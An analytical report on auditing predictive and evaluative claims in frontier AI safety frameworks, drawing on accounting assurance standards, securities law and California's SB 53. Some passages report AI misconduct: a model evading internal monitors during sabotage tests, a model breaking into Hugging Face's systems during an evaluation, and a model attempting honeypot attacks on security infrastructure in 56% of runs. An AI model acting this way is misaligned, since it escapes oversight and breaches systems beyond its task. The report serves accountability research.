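# Auditing predictions and judgments in AI safety frameworks

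## Assurance opinions and AI safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Outsiders can read these policies and whatever test results a company chooses to release, but they can rarely check either. Other industries handle this problem with audits. An independent professional examines a company's claim, using records that the public never sees, and reports a conclusion to the people who rely on it. Accountants have detailed rules for such reports, covering company accounts and many other kinds of claim, including forecasts. An Illinois law will make annual independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028, so auditors will need to know what conclusions about AI safety claims they can honestly sign.

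OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before it released the model GPT-6 Astra. The document contains both a measurement and a judgment. The measurement comes from "jailbreak" tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. On OpenAI's cybersecurity set of these tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The judgment is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

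An auditor could settle the measurement with ordinary work: get the test set and the logs, confirm that the model tested was the one released, recount the refusals, and rerun a sample. Someone would have to decide what counts as a refusal, but after that the figure is either right or wrong, and the evidence needed to check it already exists. The auditor could not settle the judgment this way. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, which might or might not have stopped the 8.5% of requests that got past the model's own refusals. After release, attackers will try methods that the test set does not include. The word "sufficiently" also requires a view on how much remaining risk is acceptable, which testing can't determine.

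Some of the evidence also counted against the claim of sufficiency. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI weighed this against its finding that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions in alignment tests overall. An auditor who signs the claim endorses how OpenAI weighed the evidence as well as the numbers it used.

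### What a frontier safety framework contains

AI safety frameworks were originally designed as sets of if-then commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the AI developer Anthropic's first policy paired capability levels with the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Regulation in California, New York and the European Union has since built on such frameworks.

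Astra's release illustrates how the parts of a safety framework work. A framework starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a system's maintainers and build working attacks that exploit them, across many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

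Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model develops attacks from known flaws. Because Astra may have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on this set, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

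The threshold then determines what the developer must do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model at the lower "High" threshold. At the Critical threshold, this requirement also applies during development. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the level and type of safeguards. For Astra, these included training to refuse harmful requests, stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and monitoring that can halt unauthorised actions by the model. Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model.

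Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check that the right people approved a Risk Report on time, but the soundness of their decision is left to a separate external review of the reports themselves. Anthropic calls that second review an experiment and commits to it only in certain cases.

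An auditor would also have to specify the version of the framework, because "complied with its framework" means little until the report names the text and the date. Anthropic's policy was in its ninth version by July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a separate document on how its practices line up with Californian and European law.

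### The parties and parts of an assurance engagement

The International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 sets the main international rules for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is one national edition. The standard's examples include assurance on a company's sustainability report and on its compliance with a law. Accountants wrote the standard, but competent practitioners from other professions may use it if they are bound by equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. A firm of AI specialists could therefore, in principle, report under it.

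Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the AI developer, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. The intended users, who might be regulators, insurers or business customers, make decisions based on that conclusion. The developer may commission the work and may be one of the users, but it cannot be the only user, because the purpose is to raise the confidence of someone other than the party making the claim.

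An assurance engagement can't start without suitable criteria, which are the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating the subject. "Sufficiently minimize" may not be suitable. The developer applies the criteria to its safeguards and makes a claim, such as "the safeguards meet the standard in our framework". The practitioner gathers evidence on whether that claim contains a material misstatement, which is roughly an error or omission large enough to matter to the report's users, and then writes the conclusion. The developer must also have its own reasonable basis for the claim, and hiring an auditor doesn't provide one.

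Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can either check a company's own measurement or evaluation of the subject (an attestation engagement) or measure or evaluate it themselves (a direct engagement). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than twenty organisations, calls for something close to a combination of the two. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information.

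### Reasonable and limited assurance

A practitioner can work to either of two levels of assurance, which differ in what accountants call engagement risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially misstated. This definition excludes the risk that an auditor is needlessly harsh on a good claim.

Part of this risk is outside the practitioner's control, since some claims are error-prone by nature and the company's own checks may miss the errors. The practitioner does control the chance that the audit work will miss them too. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level, while for limited assurance they do less and accept a higher risk.

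| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk of wrongly passing the claim | Acceptable in the circumstances, but higher | Acceptably low |
| Planning | Find the areas where a material misstatement is likely | Find and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| The company's controls over the claim | Consider the process that produced the claim | Evaluate the design of the relevant controls, confirm by more than interviews that they exist, and test them where the conclusion depends on them |
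| Typical evidence | More interviews and broad comparisons, fewer items | More items, and comparisons precise enough to expose a material error |
| Form of conclusion | Negative | Positive |

A simple compliance claim is that the developer ran every test its framework requires before release. For reasonable assurance, an auditor might trace a large sample of the required tests to their original logs, find out who can alter those logs, and try out the control that blocks a release while tests are outstanding. For limited assurance, it might be enough to interview the staff in charge, compare the list of required tests with a summary of completion dates, and open a few logs.

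The auditor's conclusion would then be worded differently at the two levels of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition has model wording for this type of claim. The reasonable-level wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". Applied to the developer's claim, this becomes an opinion that the developer ran the required tests, in all material respects. The limited-level wording first refers to the auditor's work ("Based on the procedures performed and evidence obtained") and then makes a statement about the auditor: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the developer failed to run the tests.

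The rules do not allow an auditor to give a negative-form conclusion after merely glancing at a file and noticing no problem. An auditor who finds signs of a material misstatement must investigate until it is clear whether there is one. If the auditor has too little evidence, they cannot give a clean conclusion, even if nothing suspicious has turned up. Because the conclusion's meaning depends on the work behind it, a limited assurance report ordinarily describes that work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does. It must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

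### Why "limited" does not mean half as sure

The standard does not assign numbers to limited or reasonable assurance, and under it the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified. Limited assurance ranges from an increase in users' confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to a level just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples, use judgment, and mostly see evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

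The appropriate level of assurance within that range depends partly on the consequences for users if the conclusion is wrong. Under the standard's guidance, those consequences may be so serious that nothing below reasonable assurance would be meaningful. This is a problem for AI safety because a false claim that safeguards prevent severe harm could be that serious, but strong evidence for such claims is hard to get.

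An auditor also cannot avoid these problems by offering limited assurance, which involves less work but still requires a claim that an auditor could have examined fully. If the criteria or subject matter are unsuitable for reasonable assurance, they are also unsuitable for limited assurance. If an auditor finds partway through that there isn't enough evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion, that is not an acceptable reason to change the engagement to a limited one.

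Better access would help with some of this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at level 1. At level 4, which they consider not yet feasible, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. But even a developer that hid nothing from auditors could be wrong about what attackers will be able to do next month.

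The standard does not shut out claims about the future, though its authors expected less objective evidence for them. It is stricter about systems that have to keep working: a conclusion on a process ordinarily covers only the period under examination, and the practitioner gives none on whether the process will go on functioning. Among its model conclusions there is nevertheless a positive opinion on a forecast, to the effect that the forecast "is properly prepared, in all material respects," on the basis of stated criteria. That is an opinion on how the company made the forecast, and it could be correct even if the forecast later failed. (Financial forecasts also have a standard of their own, ISAE 3400.)

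A single report may contain separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance on Astra's 91.5% and treat the sufficiency of its safeguards differently. It is an open question whether an auditor can give assurance on a claim whose truth depends on the future or on somebody's judgment, or only on how the developer arrived at the claim.

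## What a predictive or evaluative safety claim asserts

Frontier safety frameworks, and the reports developers publish under them, contain four kinds of claim: records of what the company did, evaluations of whether that was good enough, predictions, and conditionals ("if this holds, the risk stays low"). What an auditor can conclude depends on the kind of claim, and one sentence often combines several, so the auditor has to separate them before deciding what evidence to collect.

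### Records, evaluations, predictions and conditionals

Records of what a company has already done are the easiest to audit. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, requires each Risk Report to cover the "mitigations we have implemented as of the coverage date". An auditor can compare the reported mitigations with the company's systems on that date.

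Test results are also records, but auditors need to state their limits carefully. During a hacking evaluation in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build a "honeypot" test, in which a model can attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI said it ran these tests without cyber safeguards and that the figures do not describe normal use. An auditor who confirmed the figures would have to repeat that caveat, or readers might conclude that Astra never attempts such attacks when customers use it.

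Evaluative claims compare the facts with a standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists numbered claims about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". People who agree on every fact behind such a claim can still disagree about the claim because they apply different standards.

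A predictive safety claim is about what will happen. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to "continuously meet" this standard itself, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

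Google DeepMind has worded its safety claims in different ways. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". According to its web page about the framework, *Frontier Safety*, the protocols "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable". The first claim is about an aim, which the company can have even if the protocols fail. The second is a prediction that every one of its most advanced models will remain reliable, so one unreliable model would prove it wrong. Before starting work, an auditor would need the company to choose one of these claims.

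A company's promises about its own conduct resemble predictions but are easier to audit. Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against weapons misuse. An auditor can't confirm in December that the company will keep this promise in June, but can check in July whether it did. Anthropic also has more control over whether it keeps the promise than over what attackers do.

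Conditional claims are easy to misread because showing that "if A, then B" is true doesn't show that A is true. OpenAI's retrospective testing led it to believe that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". An auditor could test that claim by replaying the incident with the safeguards switched on. But Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that broke in, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The claim about the safeguards may well be correct even though the break-in happened.

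If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it has committed to require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and to delay its work as needed. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic never broke this commitment but also never had to act on it.

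### Taking the two central claims apart

Release decisions usually depend on the claims "the safeguards are sufficient" and "the model is below the threshold." An auditor can use records to settle some parts of each claim, but not others.

| Part | "The safeguards are sufficient" | "The model is below the threshold" | What records can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The safeguards were running on the released model, and tests of them gave these results | Tests of this version of the model gave these scores | Nearly all of it |
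| Predictive | New attacks will seldom get through, and the safeguards will keep working | Users will not get much more out of the model than the testers did | How the developer made the prediction, but not whether it will come true |
| Evaluative | The remaining risk is low enough | What the model can do falls short of what the threshold describes | Nothing, until someone fixes the standard |

The factual part of a sufficiency claim is worth auditing even if no other part is. Constantin reports that OpenAI had applied its new monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work since 7 August, and that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Deployment logs would show whether the monitoring was on, and timed trials would show how often alerts arrived in time. The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to check, because the safeguard missing there was one OpenAI had not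 switched on.

The predictive part is about future attackers. Test results are relevant to it, but inferring "attackers will rarely get through" from "our testers rarely got through" requires assumptions about attackers' skill, patience and numbers. An auditor can ask whether those assumptions were reasonable when the developer made them.

A claim that a model is "below the threshold" rests on judgment as well as measurement. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and reasonable people could disagree about how many is "many". The claim also concerns what the model could already do, which developers must partly infer from what it did in tests, because a model that failed every test might have passed with better tools or prompts.

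Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder still. Under the current policy, models meet it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company also counts the threshold as met if automation of research probably explains a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For this it must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate.

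In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would mean achieving that gain in one year.

An auditor could check much of the data on computing power and efficiency. The rest of the definition is less tractable:

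- The comparison is with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The expected rate describes a world that nobody can observe.
- It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which is a judgment about causes.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, which is a prediction.

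Anthropic has made two statements about this threshold that seem to conflict. The first is in a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), dated 9 November 2026, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

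The distinction affects when Anthropic must obtain an external review. It must do so when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed this threshold. A determination about expected models does not identify a model that has crossed it, so an auditor checking whether the duty had begun would first have to find out which model, if any, Anthropic had in mind.

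Developers have been open about how much judgment is involved. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on those assessments alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It is much easier to support the claim that a threshold cannot be ruled out than the claim that a model is below it, because the developer only has to show that its evidence leaves the matter open, and an auditor can examine that evidence. If a framework requires the stronger safeguards in either case, the developer may never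 need to make the harder claim.

### Is "sufficient" a suitable criterion?

ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have. Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria lead to information that the users can understand. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria.

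A claim that safeguards are "sufficient", with nothing added, is relevant because regulators and insurers want to know whether safeguards are good enough, but it does badly on the other four criteria.

A safety claim is incomplete if it leaves open which harms count, over what period, against which attackers, and how much risk may remain. Such a claim is also unreliable because two competent auditors with identical evidence could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Anthropic makes a similar point in its policy, saying that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment and mitigation look like. The company would eventually like third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

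Neutrality is a problem when the company that wants to release a model also decides what "sufficient" means, possibly after seeing the test results. The same concern applies beyond OpenAI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's framework, includes the criticism that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". ISAE 3000 lets a company write its own criteria, but an auditor must then examine more closely whether they are suitable.

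The ordinary word "sufficient" also fails on understandability, because each reader will supply a different acceptable level of risk and assume that the auditor used the same one. More technical wording can also be ambiguous. Anthropic once described its research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. It later rewrote the definition because people could read this as doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity need not double progress.

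Suppose that the developer, the auditor and every outside expert agreed that a model's safeguards left a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of severe harm. The claim that the safeguards are sufficient would be true if the framework set the limit at 1 in 100, and false if it set the limit at 1 in 10,000. If the framework set no limit, more evidence about the safeguards would not help, because the auditor would have nothing to compare the risk with. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, an auditor therefore cannot give either reasonable or limited assurance on the bare claim that safeguards are sufficient.

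A developer could also state a limit without using a probability. It could say that its model must give attackers no more help than freely available tools do, or that its safeguards must withstand a specified team of testers for a specified time. An auditor might find these limits hard to test, but would know what the developer was claiming.

Some developers have moved away from promising an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic committed in version 2.2 of its policy (May 2025) to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It dropped this commitment in February 2026 because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others with weaker protections continued, the world could become less safe. Its Risk Reports must now explain whether and why the company believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". An auditor can confirm that the explanation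 is there and that its facts are right. To agree with it, the auditor would have to weigh catastrophic risks against benefits to society, and accountants have no criteria for that.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on Californian and European law, would be the natural place for a stated limit. It has sections on risk tiers and on "systemic risk acceptance determination". An auditor asked to report on sufficiency should start there and check whether the wording is precise enough for two auditors to apply it the same way.

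### Criteria for the process

A developer could reply that the criteria could describe the work a careful company does before it calls its safeguards sufficient, rather than an outcome. The claim would then be something like "we decided that the safeguards were sufficient by following the procedure in section 4". An auditor could check whether the company tested the final version of the model, whether outside testers took part, whether engineers fixed the weaknesses they found, and whether the right people saw the unfavourable results before approving the release.

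This approach is defensible because such criteria can pass all five tests, and a bad process is often a sign of a bad decision. The model opinion in ISAE 3000 that a forecast "is properly prepared" is based on the same approach.

However, the opinion no longer covers what most readers want to know. A company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Readers may also miss the change, because "the company properly determined that its safeguards are sufficient" is easy to remember as "the safeguards are sufficient".

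Process criteria can reward the wrong behaviour. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses under an earlier version of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and wrote that the delay had allowed better elicitation and better evaluations. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but judged there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. An auditor checking deadlines would have found the three-day delay, which did no harm and probably some good. The missing techniques mattered more, but a process audit would have caught them only if its criteria listed them. Checking whether Anthropic followed the required steps could not establish whether it was right that the risk was low, because that depends on the models.

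Criteria can also describe measurable performance, which puts them between a list of steps and a verdict on safety. Anthropic commits to filters against weapons misuse that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier set of its own filters. An auditor could run the same attacks against both and compare the results. For models that pass its research threshold, Anthropic also plans internal testing that finds more potential jailbreaks than all participants combined in its established bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. An auditor could compare the two counts.

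An opinion on such criteria would cover how well the safeguards work, which a pure process opinion does not. But attackers improve, so filters as robust as last year's may no longer be robust enough. The developer also has to persuade users that the benchmark is a good one, because the auditor vouches only for the comparison.

### What "we believe" commits a company to

Developers often put "we believe" in front of their judgments. OpenAI introduced its claim about Astra's safeguards with the words "Based on that work, we believe". American securities law sets a stricter test for such statements than whether someone at the company held the belief.

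The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a provider of pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. Companies file these statements before selling shares to the public. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 makes companies liable if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits facts needed to keep it from being misleading.

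Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But she identified three ways in which a statement of opinion can still make a company liable:

- The company did not hold the belief. Anyone who writes "we believe" asserts at least that they do.
- The statement contains a false fact. Kagan's example was a company that believes its televisions have the highest resolution because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, it has misstated a fact.
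- The company left out facts about the basis for its opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, an investor would expect it to have taken some meaningful steps to find out. The statement could mislead if the company had consulted no lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice.

The Court also said that a company need not disclose every contrary fact, because investors know that opinions involve weighing facts that point in different directions. One junior lawyer's doubts would not necessarily make the opinion misleading if more senior lawyers had approved the conduct. Readers must also consider the whole document, including its hedges and disclaimers.

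Section 11 does not apply to a post on OpenAI's website, but the analysis transfers well to the Astra claim. An auditor could look for signs that the people who approved the release doubted the safeguards. The phrase "Based on that work" contains a factual claim, because OpenAI had just described weeks of delay while it strengthened and tested its protections. An auditor could check records to see whether that work took place. A reader would also expect OpenAI to have based its conclusion on thorough testing of the safeguards and to have found nothing that seriously undermined it.

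That last expectation is the most useful to an auditor and the hardest to apply. When OpenAI announced its belief on 1 September, it disclosed that a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way, and described its monitoring as a way to "rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions". Two days later, it disclosed the cases in which Astra had evaded its monitors, and added that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If OpenAI already had those results on 1 September, the *Omnicare* question would be whether they conflicted with what a reader would have taken from the first announcement. Arguably they did, because the announcement presented monitoring as a second layer of defence. But they could also be seen as ordinary contrary evidence that OpenAI had weighed and was about to publish. An auditor could establish the dates from internal records, but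 would have to judge whether the results conflicted with the announcement.

Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its research threshold. The prospectus is part of a registration statement, so claims about a frontier safety framework have already appeared in the type of document that section 11 covers.

### California's rule on safety statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The Act exempts a statement if the developer made it in good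 faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 and *Omnicare* treat plain factual errors differently. Under section 11, a company that issues shares can be liable for an untrue statement of material fact even if the mistake was innocent. SB 53's exemption covers facts as well as opinions. It would probably protect a developer that published a wrong refusal rate because of a software bug that a careful team would have missed.

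SB 53 may be more demanding than *Omnicare* about opinions. Under *Omnicare*, investors must identify particular facts whose omission made the company's opinion misleading, but the test does not directly address whether the belief was reasonable. SB 53 exempts a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A chief executive who honestly but carelessly believed that the safeguards were sufficient would fall outside the exemption. The state would still have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, which is difficult if nobody has defined "sufficient".

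The Act does not define "reasonable under the circumstances" either. But the phrase focuses on what the developer knew and did when it made the statement, so a later catastrophe would not automatically make the statement unlawful, nor would a year without incidents prove it reasonable. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption should keep dated records of its tests, its assumptions and any objections from staff.

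## How auditors examine a financial forecast

Accountants already report on one kind of prediction, the financial forecast, under a standard called ISAE 3400. It appears in the *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022) of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISAE 3400 is six pages long, compared with fifty for ISAE 3000, which the IAASB also writes. The IAASB is unlikely to change ISAE 3400 soon, because its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no project to revise it.

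The standard covers prospective financial information, which means financial information based on assumptions about events that may occur and actions a company may take. Companies put such information in share prospectuses, annual reports and documents for lenders. An auditor who examines it needs evidence that:

- management's assumptions about what it expects are "not unreasonable", and any "what if" assumptions suit the purpose of the document
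- management has worked out the figures correctly from those assumptions
- the document presents the figures properly and discloses every material assumption, marking which are expectations and which are "what if"
- the figures are consistent with the company's past accounts and use appropriate accounting principles.

The phrase "not unreasonable" allows for more than one acceptable forecast. One manager might expect sales to grow by 3% and another by 6%, and an auditor could accept either figure if it had decent support.

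### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is based on best-estimate assumptions, which describe the events management expects and the actions it expects to take. A projection is based at least partly on hypothetical assumptions, which management need not expect to come true. Start-ups and companies considering a major change use projections. One document can contain both, such as a forecast for the first year and a projection for the next five.

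Suppose a bicycle maker can build 10,000 bicycles a year in its own plant. Each sells for $500 and costs $300 in parts and labour, which leaves $200. Fixed costs, such as rent, are $1.2 million a year. The company expects to sell 9,000 bicycles next year, so its forecast profit is 9,000 × $200 − $1.2 million, or $600,000.

Management also wants to know what would happen if a large retail chain stocked its bicycles and sales reached 14,000. The same formula gives a profit of $1.6 million, but the plant can't build the last 4,000 bicycles. If a subcontractor builds them for $450 each, the company keeps only $50 on each, and the profit is $1 million.

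| | Forecast | Projection that ignores capacity | Corrected projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles from own plant | 9,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Bicycles from subcontractor | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Left after cost of bicycles | $1.8 million | $2.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Fixed costs | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Profit | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |

The auditor needs evidence for the 9,000 sales, such as orders and past results. The 14,000 assumes that the chain will place an order. The auditor does not need evidence for that assumption, as long as it suits the purpose of the projection and the auditor has no reason to think it clearly unrealistic. However, the auditor must also consider whether management has accounted for all the assumption's significant consequences, and the $1.6 million figure fails that check. In the standard's own example, a company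 that assumes sales beyond its plant's capacity has to include the cost of a bigger plant or of an alternative such as subcontracting.

A projection is a conditional claim, like the ones in safety frameworks. For example, an auditor examines a bicycle maker's claim that it will make about $1 million if a retail chain stocks its bicycles, without judging whether the chain will stock them.

### Accepting or refusing the work

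Before agreeing to examine a forecast, an auditor considers who will use it and for what, how widely the company will distribute it, what kind of assumptions it contains and how long a period it covers. The auditor should refuse or withdraw from the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or the forecast will be inappropriate for its intended use.

The second ground for refusal applies even when the figures are sound. The bicycle maker's projection might help its directors decide whether to approach the chain, but it would be a bad basis for selling shares to the public, who might take $1 million as the expected profit. An AI developer could similarly ask an auditor to examine whether a model is safe for a trial with 50 vetted customers, then cite the report when it releases the model to everyone. An auditor who expects this should refuse the work.

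The auditor and the company then agree on terms, usually in a letter that makes management responsible for the assumptions and for handing over the data behind them. *AT Section 301*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, explains why the auditor can't supply the assumptions. Forecasts depend on the company's own plans and actions, so only the company can take responsibility for what it assumes. An accountant may analyze a project using their own assumptions, but may not call the analysis a forecast, and it would not be suitable for general use.

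This rule would make many AI safety claims hard to audit. If a developer calls its safeguards sufficient without describing the attackers it has in mind, an auditor might fill in the description and test against that, but would then be examining their own claim. The developer has to write down its assumptions first, even if the auditor's questions prompt it to do so.

### Knowing the company and its past errors

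An auditor needs to know the business well enough to notice when a significant assumption is missing. Under ISAE 3400, this includes learning how the company prepares its forecasts: who does the work and how experienced they are, what controls apply, how the company develops its assumptions, and how well it documents the support for them. The auditor also looks at how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were and what caused any large errors.

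Past errors are useful because companies tend to err in one direction. *Review of Prospective Financial Statements* (Dainelli and Mengoni, 2025) cites a study of more than 500 American firms in which managers' earnings forecasts were too optimistic on average. In that study, managers had more incentive to misrepresent their prospects when the market was poor at assessing forecasts. In another study, of 46 Canadian companies, 97.5% of forward-looking disclosures were good news.

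These studies concern profits, and AI developers may behave differently. But the American managers had more reason to mislead when outsiders could not easily assess their claims, and outsiders cannot easily assess an AI developer's claims about its safeguards. An auditor should therefore ask the developer for its earlier predictions about what its models could do and how its safeguards would perform, and compare them with what happened. For OpenAI, these would include its underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face. The auditor would want to know what caused the error and whether OpenAI used the same method for its current estimate.

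The auditor also considers the length of the forecast. Assumptions become more speculative the further ahead they extend, and the forecast should stop where management no longer has a reasonable basis for them. For a company launching a new product, the forecast might be short and divided into weeks or months. A company whose only business is a building on a long lease could reasonably forecast much further ahead. If part of the forecast period has already passed, the auditor considers how thoroughly to check the actual results for that part.

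### Evidence for the assumptions

For best-estimate assumptions, the auditor gathers evidence from inside and outside the company, assesses how reliable it is, compares the assumptions with past results, and checks that the company can carry out its plans. ICAI's *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information* (2007), the Indian accountancy institute's version of the standard, gives budgets, wage agreements, patents and records of unfilled orders as examples of internal evidence. Its examples of external evidence include government and industry publications, economic forecasts, proposed laws and reports on changing technology.

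Neither version includes guidance on how to weigh this evidence. Dainelli and Mengoni found no established framework for doing so, and they propose that reviewers rebuild the forecast themselves. In their example, a company forecasts revenue growth of 10% in an industry growing by 4%. The gap might be justified if the company has launched an innovative product. After accounting for both industry growth and the new product, the reviewer might arrive at 7%, and would then judge the company's forecast to be optimistic. ISAE 3400 does not require auditors to rebuild the forecast, and the reviewer's 7% would also involve plenty of judgment.

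The auditor should spend the most effort on the assumptions that affect the forecast most. If the bicycle maker sells 5% fewer bicycles than it forecast, its profit falls by $90,000, or 15%. If it has to cut its price by 5%, its profit falls by $225,000, or 37.5%. The auditor would therefore want stronger evidence for the price than for the number of sales, and would check more carefully whether the company had told readers how much its profit depends on the price.

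### Arithmetic and disclosure

Once satisfied with the assumptions, the auditor checks that the figures follow from them by recalculating the figures and looking for inconsistencies. Management's planned actions must be compatible with each other, and amounts that depend on a common variable, such as an interest rate, must all use the same value for it. The auditor also obtains a written statement in which management confirms what the forecast is for and that it includes all the significant assumptions, and accepts responsibility for it.

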